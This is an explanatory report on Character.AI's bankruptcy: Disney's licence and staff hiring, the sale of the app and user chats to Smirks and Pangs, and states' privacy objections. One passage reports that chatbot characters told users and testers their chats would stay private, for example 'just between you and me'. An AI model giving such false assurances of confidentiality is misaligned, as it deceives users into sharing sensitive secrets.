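The same figures show roughly how the parties divided the price. Disney would lose $5.5 million whoever won, so that sum in effect paid for what Disney would keep in any case, including the chance to hire the staff. Disney would spend the other $14.5 million only if it won the licence and the claims. On this view, a rival should have had to beat only the $14.5 million plus the fee, as the states argued.

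The break-up fee is also open to question. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court allows such fees only if they are necessary to preserve the value of the estate, for instance by persuading a bidder to make or keep an offer. Disney had already paid an advance and hired the people who would use the technology, so it probably needed little persuading. Judge Brendan Shannon still let the fee stand. Since nobody outbid Disney, the estate will not have to pay it.

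### $180 million for the staff

Under the term sheet, up to six "Key Employees", including the chief executive, had to accept offers from Disney within ten days of the September agreement. Disney also had to make offers to at least 60 other employees. These numbers add up to 66, which is how many people accepted, so Character Technologies knew in September that it would probably lose about three quarters of its staff.

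The term sheet also contains Disney's estimate of what the new employees would cost, based on a preliminary review of about 65 people:

- Salaries, bonuses and Disney stock would come to about $60 million a year.
- A separate retention pool of $30 million would go to employees who stayed, in instalments on the first and second anniversaries of their hiring.
- Pay and retention together would come to about $180 million over three years.

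These figures do not quite add up. Three years at $60 million already make $180 million, and the retention pool would bring the total to $210 million. Disney may have expected some people to leave. If about one in six positions were empty on average, pay would fall to $150 million and the total would be $180 million. The annual figure may also already include some of the retention money. Either way, $180 million is a forecast of Disney's spending, and employees who leave early will receive less.

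Rijo calculates that the annual figure is about $923,000 per person. Character Technologies spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits in the first eight months of 2026, a rate of nearly $30 million a year, or about $344,000 for each of the 86 employees it had at the end of September. Disney's average is about 2.7 times as high, but it includes stock, which the Character Technologies figure probably leaves out. Individual pay presumably also varies widely around Disney's average, with senior executives and researchers receiving much more than junior staff.

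None of this money goes to the estate, and the hiring did not depend on the auction. Eight states objected that a rival could have taken the licence from Disney but not the staff (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*).

### The release and the other protections

Disney also asked for legal protection. The company at first proposed to tell creditors only that it would sell the assets "free and clear of all encumbrances". After the states objected, it rewrote the notice to list ten provisions of the order that Disney wanted from the court, as Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object*, reports. The proposed order includes these protections:

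- **A release.** Character Technologies would give up its claims against Disney and the former staff Disney hired, from "the beginning of time" until the closing or the court's order, whichever is later.
- **An injunction.** The court would bar certain claims against Disney by people with lawsuits and by government authorities.
- **No successor liability.** Nobody could hold Disney responsible for the old company's conduct on the ground that it had carried on the business.
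- **Approval of the September agreements.** The court would treat the licence, the transition services and the prepayment agreement as a "single, interrelated, and integrated transaction".

Lawyers commonly use the phrase "the beginning of time" in releases, and it matters less than the list of people covered. A release by the company covers only the company's own claims, which now belong to the estate. These could include a claim that executives neglected the company's interests while negotiating jobs for themselves. Such claims can be worth something to creditors because insurance sometimes pays for them. The injunction would also restrict people who never agreed to the deal, possibly including injured families.

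The fourth provision matters because Character Technologies granted releases to Disney and Anand before it filed for bankruptcy. The estate could try to challenge those releases, as it could the payments from the Google deal, but a court order approving the whole transaction would make that very difficult.

Rijo reports that 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to this in a 27-page filing on 23 October. They asked Shannon to give other bidders a fair chance and not to use an order about bidding rules "to bless" the earlier agreements, though they did not ask him to cancel those agreements. They also wanted the company to send people with injury claims a notice in plain language and post it in the app.

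Eight more states joined on 28 October, calling Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases". That is probably too strong, because the code has an obvious use for a company that has just hired the people who wrote it. Without a licence, Disney could face a trade secrets suit whenever those employees rebuilt something similar. But that means the licence protects Disney much as the release does, so the states had good reason to ask how much of the $20 million was for technology.

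The US Trustee objected separately, and the coalition joined that objection too. A minor identified as A.D. filed a statement through a guardian. The company replied on 27 October, and Disney joined its reply. By early November, 40 states and the District of Columbia had objected, according to Rijo. After the company revised the bidding rules, only Florida still objected to the wording of the order.

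The revised notice gave creditors much more detail about what Disney would receive. The company published it on its blog as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, in dense legal language that few users of the app were likely to understand.

Shannon approved the bidding rules without deciding whether Disney will get these protections, because they would be granted in the order approving the sale. On 2 December the company announced that Disney was the successful bidder, so Shannon will have to consider the protections at the sale hearing.

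### Did the staff receive money that should have gone to creditors?

Disney expects to spend $180 million on the employees and $20 million on the company they left. Rijo points out that creditors have a claim only on the $20 million. If Disney was really paying for the business, it could have offered the company more and the employees less.

Disney's answer is in the term sheet, under which pay, bonuses and stock go directly to employees and "will not constitute consideration payable to the Company". The company's defence rests mainly on its long, failed search for a buyer and on the independent directors who, Rijo reports, weighed Disney's offer against another. The transition services were meant to keep the app safe after a deal, which was one of the directors' concerns. Chief executive Colin Adams called the final result "a successful outcome for all of our stakeholders".

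The employees were not property that the estate could sell. Most American workers can leave at any time, and California, where Character Technologies has its headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Disney could therefore have recruited many of the staff without buying anything. If the company had refused to cooperate, the employees might have gone to several employers, and the creditors would have received nothing when they left.

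But the company had something to sell. The states quote a term giving Disney "the right to solicit and hire certain Company employees". A prospective buyer often has to promise not to recruit a company's staff before it can examine the business, and the August confidentiality agreement may have included such a promise. Even if it didn't, Disney wanted the code, the releases and a smooth transfer of the whole team, and creditors could reasonably expect the company to charge for these.

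The old salaries give a rough upper limit on how much value could have moved from creditors to staff. At about $344,000 a year, 65 people would cost $67 million over three years, or $113 million less than Disney's estimate. It would be wrong to treat the whole difference as money taken from creditors, because it includes Disney stock and these employees may have been able to earn far more at a large company than at a failing start-up. The $30 million retention pool looks more like part of a purchase price, but buyers of healthy companies pay such bonuses too.

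A higher price would have helped creditors only if the estate could not otherwise pay them in full. The company had $59.4 million when it filed. Disney still owes $12.5 million, and the app's buyer has offered $24.7 million in cash, so the total is about $96.6 million before the costs of the case and of running the app. If debts are near the bottom of the reported range of $50 million to $100 million, creditors could be paid in full and any extra money would go to shareholders. The employees owned the company after the Google deal, so some of that money might have gone to them. If debts are near the top of the range, or the states and families have large valid claims, a higher price would have helped creditors.

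Anand's conflict of interest is the most troubling part of the deal. Disney announced his new job on the day his company signed the agreements, and hiring the chief executive was one of the terms. He therefore had a personal interest in a sale to Disney, whatever part he played in the talks. Using independent directors is the usual way to deal with such a conflict and makes a fair process more likely. If the directors still agreed to too low a price, the release could stop the estate from recovering the difference from Disney or Anand.

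The public evidence does not show that the staff received money that Disney would otherwise have paid the company. A serious competing offer for the technology and team together would have been a much better test, but the exclusive period and the early hiring made such an offer unlikely.

### How the deal compares with Google's

Character Technologies has now made two licence-and-hire deals in just over two years. The table compares them.

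| | Google, 2024 | Disney, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the licence | Reportedly $2.7 billion | $20 million, including certain legal claims |
| Technology | "Current" language models, non-exclusive | Code for training, safety and serving, and nine patents; non-exclusive and perpetual |
| People hired | Both founders and reportedly dozens of others | The chief executive and most of the staff; 66 of 86 employees accepted jobs |
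| Expected staff costs | Not public | About $180 million over three years |
| Main recipients of the money | Apparently the shareholders | The employees |
| Left with the company | The app, its models, most of the staff and some new funding | The app, its models, user data and 18 employees |
| Court approval | Not needed | Needed |

Google's price was 135 times Disney's, partly because Google hired one of the inventors of the transformer, while Disney is licensing the software of an app whose maker had stopped building its own models. The prices also differ because Google seems to have included much of the value of the people it hired in its licence fee, while Disney put that value into the pay of the staff it hired.

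The company's finances help explain the change. In 2024 the founders and investors owned shares, so they benefited when Google paid through the company. By 2026 the employees owned the company, but it was heading for bankruptcy, where shareholders are paid last. If Disney had put another $30 million into the licence, creditors would have had the first claim on it. Paying the employees directly was much better for them, and it let Disney make some of the money depend on their staying.

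Google's deal weakened Character Technologies but left it able to operate. A year later, the company could still try to stay independent, as Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. Disney's deal leaves it with too few people to stay independent, and the app's future depends on a buyer that can replace those who left.

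## The sale of the app to Smirks and Pangs

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the winning bidder for Character.AI, was formed on 13 November, according to Delaware's company register, nine days after the court approved the auction rules. Character Technologies named it the stalking horse bidder on 14 November. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some debts. The notice to the court did not name the company's owner, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*.

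Investors often set up a new company to make a single purchase. If that company fails or loses a lawsuit, they normally lose only the money they put into it. This protection is very valuable to investors who own an app with Character.AI's history. It also means a family harmed by the app after the sale might win in court and find that the company has little property besides the app.

### The dispute over the hidden backer

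Smirks and Pangs signed its contract on 16 November. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), Kai McPheeters signed for the company as "Authorized Signatory", and copies of its legal notices go to the law firm Cooley. Creditors could not tell from either name whose money was behind the bid.

On 19 November Character Technologies asked the court to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor secret. It argued that the name was "commercially sensitive" because disclosing it could reveal the sponsor's investment strategy and make it harder for the bidder to compete in AI (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

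The request had some legal basis. Court papers in a US bankruptcy are public by default, but a judge must protect confidential commercial information if a party asks. Investors also have an ordinary reason for secrecy, because rivals who learn what a fund wants to buy may bid against it.

But the judge and the creditors needed the owner's name for other reasons. Character Technologies had told the court that Smirks and Pangs had no connection to it apart from the sale agreement, and outsiders could not verify this without knowing who the owner was. Shannon would also find it hard to decide whether an unidentified buyer had acted in good faith. The state attorneys general were also concerned because the owner would control millions of private chats. They asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder and to refuse it a $350,000 break-up fee.

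Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the bidder in the week of 23 November, on the condition that Character Technologies reveal who was behind it, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that dates the approval to 24 November.

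The general deadline for objections to the sale had passed six days earlier, so anyone who wanted to object to Octave in particular was probably too late. A week after the disclosure, Octave's company more than doubled its cash offer.

### Octave Advisors and its plans

Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors, owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal. The News International also names the fund as the backer. News reports on the sale do not give the fund's size, its investors or any experience it has running a consumer app. Two days after the auction, Dent (2026) still called the buyer a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

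Venture funds usually buy minority stakes in start-ups that have their own managers. Octave is buying a whole app whose managers and engineers have mostly gone to Disney, so it will have to find people to run it. Venture funds also commonly have to sell their investments within about ten years to pay back their investors, so Character.AI would probably be sold again, along with its users' chats.

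The only announced plan is to keep the app running. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company described the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the app and denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer". The list of assets supports the denial. A firm that only wanted the chats would have little use for the brand, the advertising accounts or dozens of supplier contracts, and would not pay to take over debts to suppliers. But if Octave cannot make the app profitable, the data could become one of the more valuable things it has left to sell.

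Making the app profitable will be hard. At the August rate, revenue is about $1.7 million a month less than the average computing bill for 2026. The cash price is less than five months of revenue at that rate, but if revenue and computing costs stayed at those levels, Octave's losses would equal that price in about fifteen months, even before salaries. Octave could show more ads, limit free chats or use cheaper models, though users had already complained about ads and limits.

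### What the $10 million contract covered

The November papers, as Rijo describes them, gave Smirks and Pangs nearly everything outside Disney's package:

- the website, the mobile apps, the brand and nine patents
- all the AI models, including their weights
- users' account information and chats, with records of their consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks
- advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the company earns money from other firms' ads
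- 55 contracts

Disney's licence also covers nine patents, presumably the same ones. If so, Smirks and Pangs would own them, but Disney could keep using them permanently. The advertising accounts matter because ads brought in almost half of the app's revenue in August, and a new owner without the accounts would probably have to apply to the advertising networks again.

The debts that the buyer agreed to take over include "cure costs", which are what a company already owes under the contracts it passes on to a buyer. Bankruptcy law lets a company transfer its contracts this way, often even if a contract forbids it, but someone must first pay these costs. A firm that rents chips to Character.AI could therefore be paid in full if the buyer wants its contract, while suppliers whose contracts nobody wants have to wait with the other unsecured creditors.

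Smirks and Pangs had to pay a deposit of $1 million by 18 November. A seller can usually keep the deposit if the buyer breaks the contract. The deadline for closing was 31 December, two weeks later than the date in the model contract.

### Promises that expire at closing

In the signed contract, Character Technologies also made representations, or statements that certain facts are true, that were not in the model contract. They concern users' consent, age checks, minors and the company's dealings with state attorneys general. If an important representation turns out to be false, the buyer can usually refuse to complete the purchase.

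These representations expire at closing, as is normal in a bankruptcy sale. Creditors want to be sure that a buyer will not ask for its money back a year later, and by then the estate may have nothing left to pay with. Smirks and Pangs can therefore use the representations to back out of the purchase before closing, but not to claim compensation afterwards.

The assurances in the sale contract give users very little protection. Character Technologies made them to the buyer, so a user who never properly consented to the use of their chats could not sue for breach of the contract. The assurances cover many of the same issues as the states' investigations, which suggests that these issues worried Smirks and Pangs.

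Smirks and Pangs made no similar promises about how it would treat users after the closing. Constantin reports that, according to the states, the contract would have let the buyer ignore both Character.AI's privacy policy and users' requests to delete their data. The states also argue that the law forbids a transfer on these terms.

### The court order the buyer wanted

The contract also required particular terms in the court's order approving the sale. Shannon would have to approve the transfer of chats and account data without "any further consent of any third parties". He would also have to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the closing. The order could not impose duties that the buyer had not accepted.

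The finding on liability is meant to stop a family whose child was harmed in 2025 from suing the new owner. It would be harder to apply to someone who talks with the same character before and after the sale. Suppose a character encourages a user to self-harm in December, before the sale, and again in February, after it. The new owner would be responsible only for the February conversation. But the software may include the December messages in the model's input in February, and the user's lawyer could argue that the new owner chose to allow this.

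The data could also make it harder for the new owner to claim that it did not foresee a danger. Hong reports that the sale included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. If those scores indicate, for example, who has talked about suicide, Smirks and Pangs would have that information from its first day as owner.

The ban on imposing duties the buyer has not accepted adds little to the limits on Shannon, because a judge cannot normally make anyone buy an app on terms they reject. With or without the ban, he can approve the sale, refuse it, or name conditions and see whether the buyer agrees. He can ask for more now that there is a backup bidder, because the estate could sell to that bidder if Smirks and Pangs withdrew. But the backup bid is lower, and any delay would cost the estate money.

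### The auction of 1 December

At the auction, Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million. Immersive Holdings LLC offered $22.5 million plus some non-cash value, according to Faisal, and became the backup bidder. The number of other bidders is unclear.

Smirks and Pangs had no reason to raise its offer without a rival bidder, so competition brought the estate another $14.7 million in cash. The rival bid also weakens the states' complaint that the sale was too fast for other bidders, because at least one had time to make a serious offer. A longer sale might still have attracted more bidders.

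The company values the winning bid at more than $32 million, of which at least $7.3 million is not cash. It has not published a breakdown. In the November contract, the non-cash part was the debts the buyer would take over, including cure costs, and the final bid probably includes similar debts. Computing cost the company about $7 million a month in 2026, so one month of unpaid computing bills would account for most of the non-cash amount.

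When a buyer takes over debt, the estate saves only what it would have paid on that debt, which may be less than the full amount. If unsecured creditors receive 60 cents on the dollar, a buyer that takes over $7.3 million of their claims saves the estate about $4.4 million. The cash is therefore a safer measure of the bid.

Even at the company's own valuation, the bid is about half of the app's yearly revenue at the August rate. In 2025, executives had discussed valuing the whole company at about 33 times revenue.

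### What changed after November

The table compares the November terms with the winning bid. The number of contracts in the winning bid comes from The News International.

| | November terms | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | $24.7 million |
| Other payment | Certain debts, including cure costs | Worth more than $7 million, with no published breakdown |
| Contracts taken over | 55 | 58 |
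| Accounts of users under 18 | Included | Excluded |
| Buyer's commitments on privacy and safety | None in the contract | A general public commitment |
| Closing | By 31 December | Expected around 31 December |

In the most important change for users, the company announced on 2 December that it would not transfer the accounts of under-18 users, or any associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. It did not explain why, but 42 attorneys general had by then objected to the sale of minors' chats.

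The buyer probably gave up little in the concession. The company had barred minors from open-ended chat a year earlier, they brought in little revenue, and their accounts carried the greatest legal risk. If the company identifies minors by the birthdates users gave, the sale excludes about 2.1 million of the more than 21 million US accounts and includes the remaining 19 million or so.

The exclusion may also fail to cover many chats written by minors. Children who gave a false birthdate count as adults unless the company's age checks caught them. A user who was 16 in early 2024 is now an adult, and the company's wording seems to allow that account to be transferred with everything the user wrote at 16. The states want to protect any chat written by a minor, even if the user is now an adult.

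If Character Technologies trained its AI models on minors' chats, leaving the minors' accounts out of the sale would not remove what the models had learned from those chats.

The excluded accounts would presumably stay with Character Technologies, which expects to shut down. It may not be allowed to delete them right away, because a company being sued generally has to keep evidence, and Kentucky's case is largely about chats with minors.

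### What must happen before closing

As of 6 December, the sale needs Shannon's approval, and the hearing starts on 7 December. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the court has ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. The ombudsman, an independent adviser on sales of personal data, can recommend conditions, but Shannon decides whether to impose them.

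Opponents can still object to the new price and the terms on minors because the November contract has changed, but they have less opportunity to question whether Octave can afford to run the app. Under the rules in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, opponents could object after the auction to a winner's ability to carry out its contracts only if that winner was not a stalking horse. Suppliers with doubts about Smirks and Pangs had to raise them through a separate procedure for contracts.

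If Shannon approves the sale, US bankruptcy rules delay the order for 14 days unless he lifts the delay. An order signed on 8 December would take effect on 22 December, nine days before the planned closing. Opponents could use the 14 days to appeal and ask a court to pause the sale.

Smirks and Pangs could also back out. Its original deposit is only about 4% of the new cash price, so backing out would cost it fairly little unless the company required a larger deposit after the auction. The estate might still be able to sue for more, but Smirks and Pangs is a new company with no other business, so there may be little money to collect.

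Immersive Holdings could then buy the app for $2.2 million less in cash. The company's announcement does not name Immersive's owners, and it mentions excluding minors' accounts only for the sale to Smirks and Pangs. Shannon might therefore have to deal with an unidentified owner and children's chats again. If neither bidder completed the purchase, Character Technologies would have to find another buyer or wind the app down.

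## Private chats for sale and the states' objections

The stored conversations are the most disputed part of the sale. In November, 42 attorneys general asked Judge Brendan Shannon to reject the proposed terms, mainly because the buyer would receive years of private chats without any duty to protect them. Character Technologies replies that it is transferring a working service to a new operator, and that the transfer will not include the accounts of users under 18. US bankruptcy law has a special rule for selling customers' personal data, but it may not apply to this sale because of the wording of the company's privacy policy.

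### What the company stores

Character Technologies keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, which identifies an internet connection and often its approximate location. Bot Mutiny reports that the states also list audio calls, data on users' behaviour, device identifiers and subscribers' payment details. Users the company flagged also have a risk score.

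The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company has counted 163 million users in total, so the sale presumably also includes the chats of many people abroad, whom no American attorney general represents.

The attorneys general say that characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations in some of the chats. They say that in others, users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The states are describing the most sensitive material, and nobody has published figures on how much of it there is.

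Companies often remove names from personal data to try to make it safe to share. The states argue that this would not work here, because a long chat can contain enough about someone's job, home and location to identify them. A user who mentions a small town, a job at its only pharmacy and the date of a sister's wedding is easy to find without a name. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says AI also makes it easier to infer sensitive traits from such details. A buyer that runs the app needs to know whose chats are whose, so removing names could only help with other uses, such as training models or reselling the data.

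### What the company told users

Constantin reports that Character.AI's privacy policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the company, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). A lawyer might read the two provisions as compatible by taking "sell" to mean trading in data as a product, as a data broker does. Someone who noticed only the first provision would reasonably expect that their chats would never be sold.

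In a filing on 27 October, the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to put earlier versions on record, explain whether they had mentioned transfers in a sale or reorganisation, and show how it had told users about changes. Clauses about such transfers are standard in privacy policies, so the earlier versions may well have had one.

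The characters also assured users that their chats were private. When asked about privacy, one replied that it would share nothing without the user's "explicit permission", according to the Trustee's filing. Another, posing as a therapist, told testers from two consumer groups that their words would stay "just between you and me", Jones reports. A language model produces such lines because a therapist would plausibly say them, and the company warns users to treat what characters write as fiction. The assurances are therefore poor evidence of the company's policy but better evidence of what users believed when they shared their secrets, and a state could argue that they were deceptive.

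### The rule in section 363(b)(1)

Congress wrote the special rule after the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' details but tried to sell them when it collapsed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, then offered to accept a sale if the customer list was sold with the whole website to a buyer in a related business that would keep the privacy promises. No such sale took place, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

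The rule dates from 2005 and is in section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It works as follows:

1. The court checks whether the company gave its customers a policy that prohibits transferring their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and whether that policy was in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If not, the rule does not apply.
2. If there was such a policy, the company may still sell the information in a way that is consistent with it.
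3. For any other sale, the court must order the US Trustee to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can advise on the policy, the effects of the sale on customers' privacy, and less harmful alternatives.
4. After the hearing, the judge may approve the sale if, having considered its circumstances, he finds that nobody has shown it would violate other laws.

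The last requirement favours the seller, because opponents have to show that the sale would be illegal. But Character Technologies argued that the rule did not apply because its policy already permitted the transfer. Bot Mutiny made the same point about the states' request for an ombudsman. On this reading, customers get an ombudsman and a hearing on their privacy only if the company's policy ruled out such a transfer.

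The July update matters because the rule depends on the filing date. A company that expects to fail could avoid the rule by removing a promise from its policy a few months before filing. There is no public evidence that Character Technologies did this, but the earlier versions of the policy that the Trustee requested would help settle the question.

The rule also fits customer lists better than chats. The Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information as names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar details, plus other information that would let someone identify or contact the person. A message about depression might not count on its own. But if long chats identify their writers, as the states argue, they could fall within the definition.

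### Children's privacy and state law

Other privacy laws still apply to a bankrupt company. Federal law forbids companies to share personal information about children under 13 without verified parental permission, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) notes. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies failed to get such permission and used what minors disclosed to improve its model. The federal law doesn't cover 13- to 17-year-olds. It also generally applies only to services aimed at children and companies that actually know a user is under 13, so an 11-year-old who claimed to be 18 may get little protection.

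State laws fill some of this gap. California, for example, requires a company to get consent before it sells the data of anyone it knows to be under 16, and adults in many states can opt out of the sale of their data. But these laws usually do not count the transfer of a business in bankruptcy as a sale of data. Lawyers at the firm Alston & Bird, discussing the genetic testing company 23andMe, said this exception applies only if the buyer takes the data under the seller's privacy terms, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025).

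That condition probably gives the states their best argument about adults' chats. The November contract did not require Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, now the winning bidder, to follow Character.AI's policy, so the states can argue that the exception does not cover the transfer and that users must be able to opt out. Character Technologies could largely answer this by having the buyer make a binding commitment to follow the policy.

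The attorneys general also say that the chatbot service itself "appears to violate" state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the planned closing. The new owner will have to obey them regardless of the terms of the sale contract. The states argue that the app cannot legally be sold without the safeguards such laws require.

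### How 23andMe's customers fared

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 while holding genetic data from about 15 million people. The company first proposed an independent "data representative" to look after customers' interests. States asked for an ombudsman and a security examiner instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say*. California objected that the sale rules ignored customers' right to opt out. The court-appointed ombudsman wrote a report of more than 200 pages on the sale's privacy implications, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025).

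In June 2025, Texas, California and a group of 29 states and the District of Columbia challenged the sale of 23andMe, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe’s Proposed Bankruptcy Sale Prompts States’ Challenge* (2025). The group wanted each customer's "express, informed consent" before that customer's data was transferred, Fox Business' *States take legal action as 23andMe attempts to sell customer genetic information* reports. The challengers did not object to every possible sale.

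The eventual buyer was TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, which offered $305 million. It promised to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data, and set up a privacy advisory board. It also agreed that in a later sale or bankruptcy it would transfer the genetic data only to an owner that accepted its privacy policies.

After these promises, nearly 20 states accepted the sale, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025), though Kentucky still insisted on express consent from every customer in the state. Only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah were still actively opposed when the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri wrote its opinion. The court approved the sale on 27 June without requiring each customer's consent.

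The decision does not bind Shannon, but it suggests that a demand for individual consent is likely to fail and that a buyer can win over many states with specific commitments. The states had stronger laws to rely on in that case, because several have statutes specifically protecting genetic data, and no comparable set of laws covers chatbot conversations. On the other hand, 23andMe had a buyer with a well-known leader, while Smirks and Pangs has made only general promises and at first would not name its backer.

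### The states' nine conditions

On 14 October, two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. It was not yet an objection. The states wanted to warn potential buyers about the legal problems that would come with the app, and they reserved the right to oppose a sale later. Rijo counts nine conditions for a buyer in the notice. From Bot Mutiny's summary, they are:

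- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- limits on open-ended chats with minors
- removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- a privacy programme
- advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices
- no training of AI models on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale
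- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

Four of the nine concern data, and the other five would change how the app works. The states had failed to get Character Technologies to agree to terms before it filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy gave them another chance, because the company needed a judge's approval and was losing money every week.

Some of the conditions also cost little. Users could already delete their accounts, so letting them do so before the sale would mainly require a clear notice and enough time. The age checks and the limits on training would cost more, since a buyer might have to turn away users or do without some of its best training data. The model contract that the company published on 5 November included none of the nine conditions, so any protection would have to come from the judge's order or further negotiation.

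### The October hearing and the ombudsman

The states and the US Trustee raised the privacy issue again when they opposed the auction rules. The Trustee argued that an ombudsman was especially necessary for minors' data, health information and anything else that users "would reasonably expect to be private", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

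At the hearing on 30 October, Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections to the sale rules. He did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites the news service MLex. Disney was then the only named bidder, and its licence did not include any chats.

By 18 November the court had ordered an appointment after all. Four days earlier, Character Technologies had named Smirks and Pangs as the first bidder for the app, and the court may have changed course because there was now a definite proposal to sell the chats. The order does not necessarily mean that Shannon thinks the privacy policy forbids the transfer, since a judge can also want independent advice on an ambiguous policy.

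The Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's justice department, her task covers any sale of user accounts, chats and sensitive personal information, as well as "AI-related assets and platform operations". This goes well beyond the customer lists Congress had in mind in 2005, and it allows her to consider the AI models. She is to recommend safeguards to the court before the sale, as Alaska Native News (2026) reported in *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

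Thomson had 13 days between her appointment and the auction, and 19 before the sale hearing. That is very little time to examine the company's old privacy policies, its age checks and how its models were trained.

Thomson and the US Trustee initially opposed Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder. They withdrew their objections after Character Technologies named the bidder's backer, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Giella cites. The withdrawal concerned the choice of lead bidder and does not imply that either approved the transfer of the chats.

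### The November objection

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their objection to the Smirks and Pangs sale on 20 November. At least 42 states and the District also opposed the Disney licence that month, although it involves no chats.

The main complaint about Smirks and Pangs was that the contract let it do almost anything with the data. Bot Mutiny reports that Smirks and Pangs could ignore the privacy policy and users' requests, and could transfer the chats to an affiliate or a later owner without notifying Shannon or the people who wrote them. Oregon's attorney general objected that nothing would stop the buyer from selling the chats again (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

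The states also said that Character Technologies had given bidders, who have money at stake, information about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not given to the court, the states or users. This information could help Thomson and Shannon decide which chats are too dangerous to transfer, although a seller has good reason to tell buyers about such problems in confidence.

The states asked Shannon to reject the proposed terms. If he allowed a sale, they wanted it to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and to include binding protections for everyone else. According to Hong, their filing singles out chats that users wrote "when they were minors".

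Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder a few days later. He deferred the question of whether it may have the chats to the sale hearing on 7 and 8 December.

### Does the company's reply hold up?

Character Technologies answered its critics on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It said user information was moving with the app so that people could keep using the app, and was not going to a data buyer.

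This is a serious argument, because many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked with for years. The FTC's proposal in the Toysmart case and the exceptions in state privacy laws both treat the transfer of a whole business more leniently than the sale of a list.

But the explanation applies only to people who still use the app. The company reported about 12 million monthly users and 163 million in total. If those figures are comparable, more than nine in ten users had not opened the app in the past month. Some will return, but many have probably forgotten about their accounts. Those people gain nothing if a stranger receives their old conversations.

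Saubestre suggests that customers should have to opt in before a buyer gets their data. This would be fairly easy for a running app, because the new owner could ask people when they next log in and delete the chats of everyone who had not agreed after, say, six months. Active users would keep their characters. The buyer would lose mostly old data that it does not need to run the service, but it might lower its bid if it had hoped to train models on that data. The 23andMe court did not require such consent, but that case involved a different service and a buyer that had made detailed promises.

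#### Which accounts count as under 18

The company's promise to exclude the accounts of users under 18 depends on how it identifies them. The states say that it operated "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025" and probably classed a lot of minors' data as adult data. The company's newer software estimates age from a user's activity, which does not help much with someone who left the app in 2024 but whose chats are still on the servers. The company could run the software on those chats before the sale, but it has not said whether it will.

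The promise may also not cover people who gave their real age but have since turned 18. If the declared ages on the 2.1 million accounts were spread evenly from 13 to 17 in March 2025, more than a third of these users will be adults by the planned closing. More than 700,000 of the accounts would then go to the buyer if only current minors were excluded.

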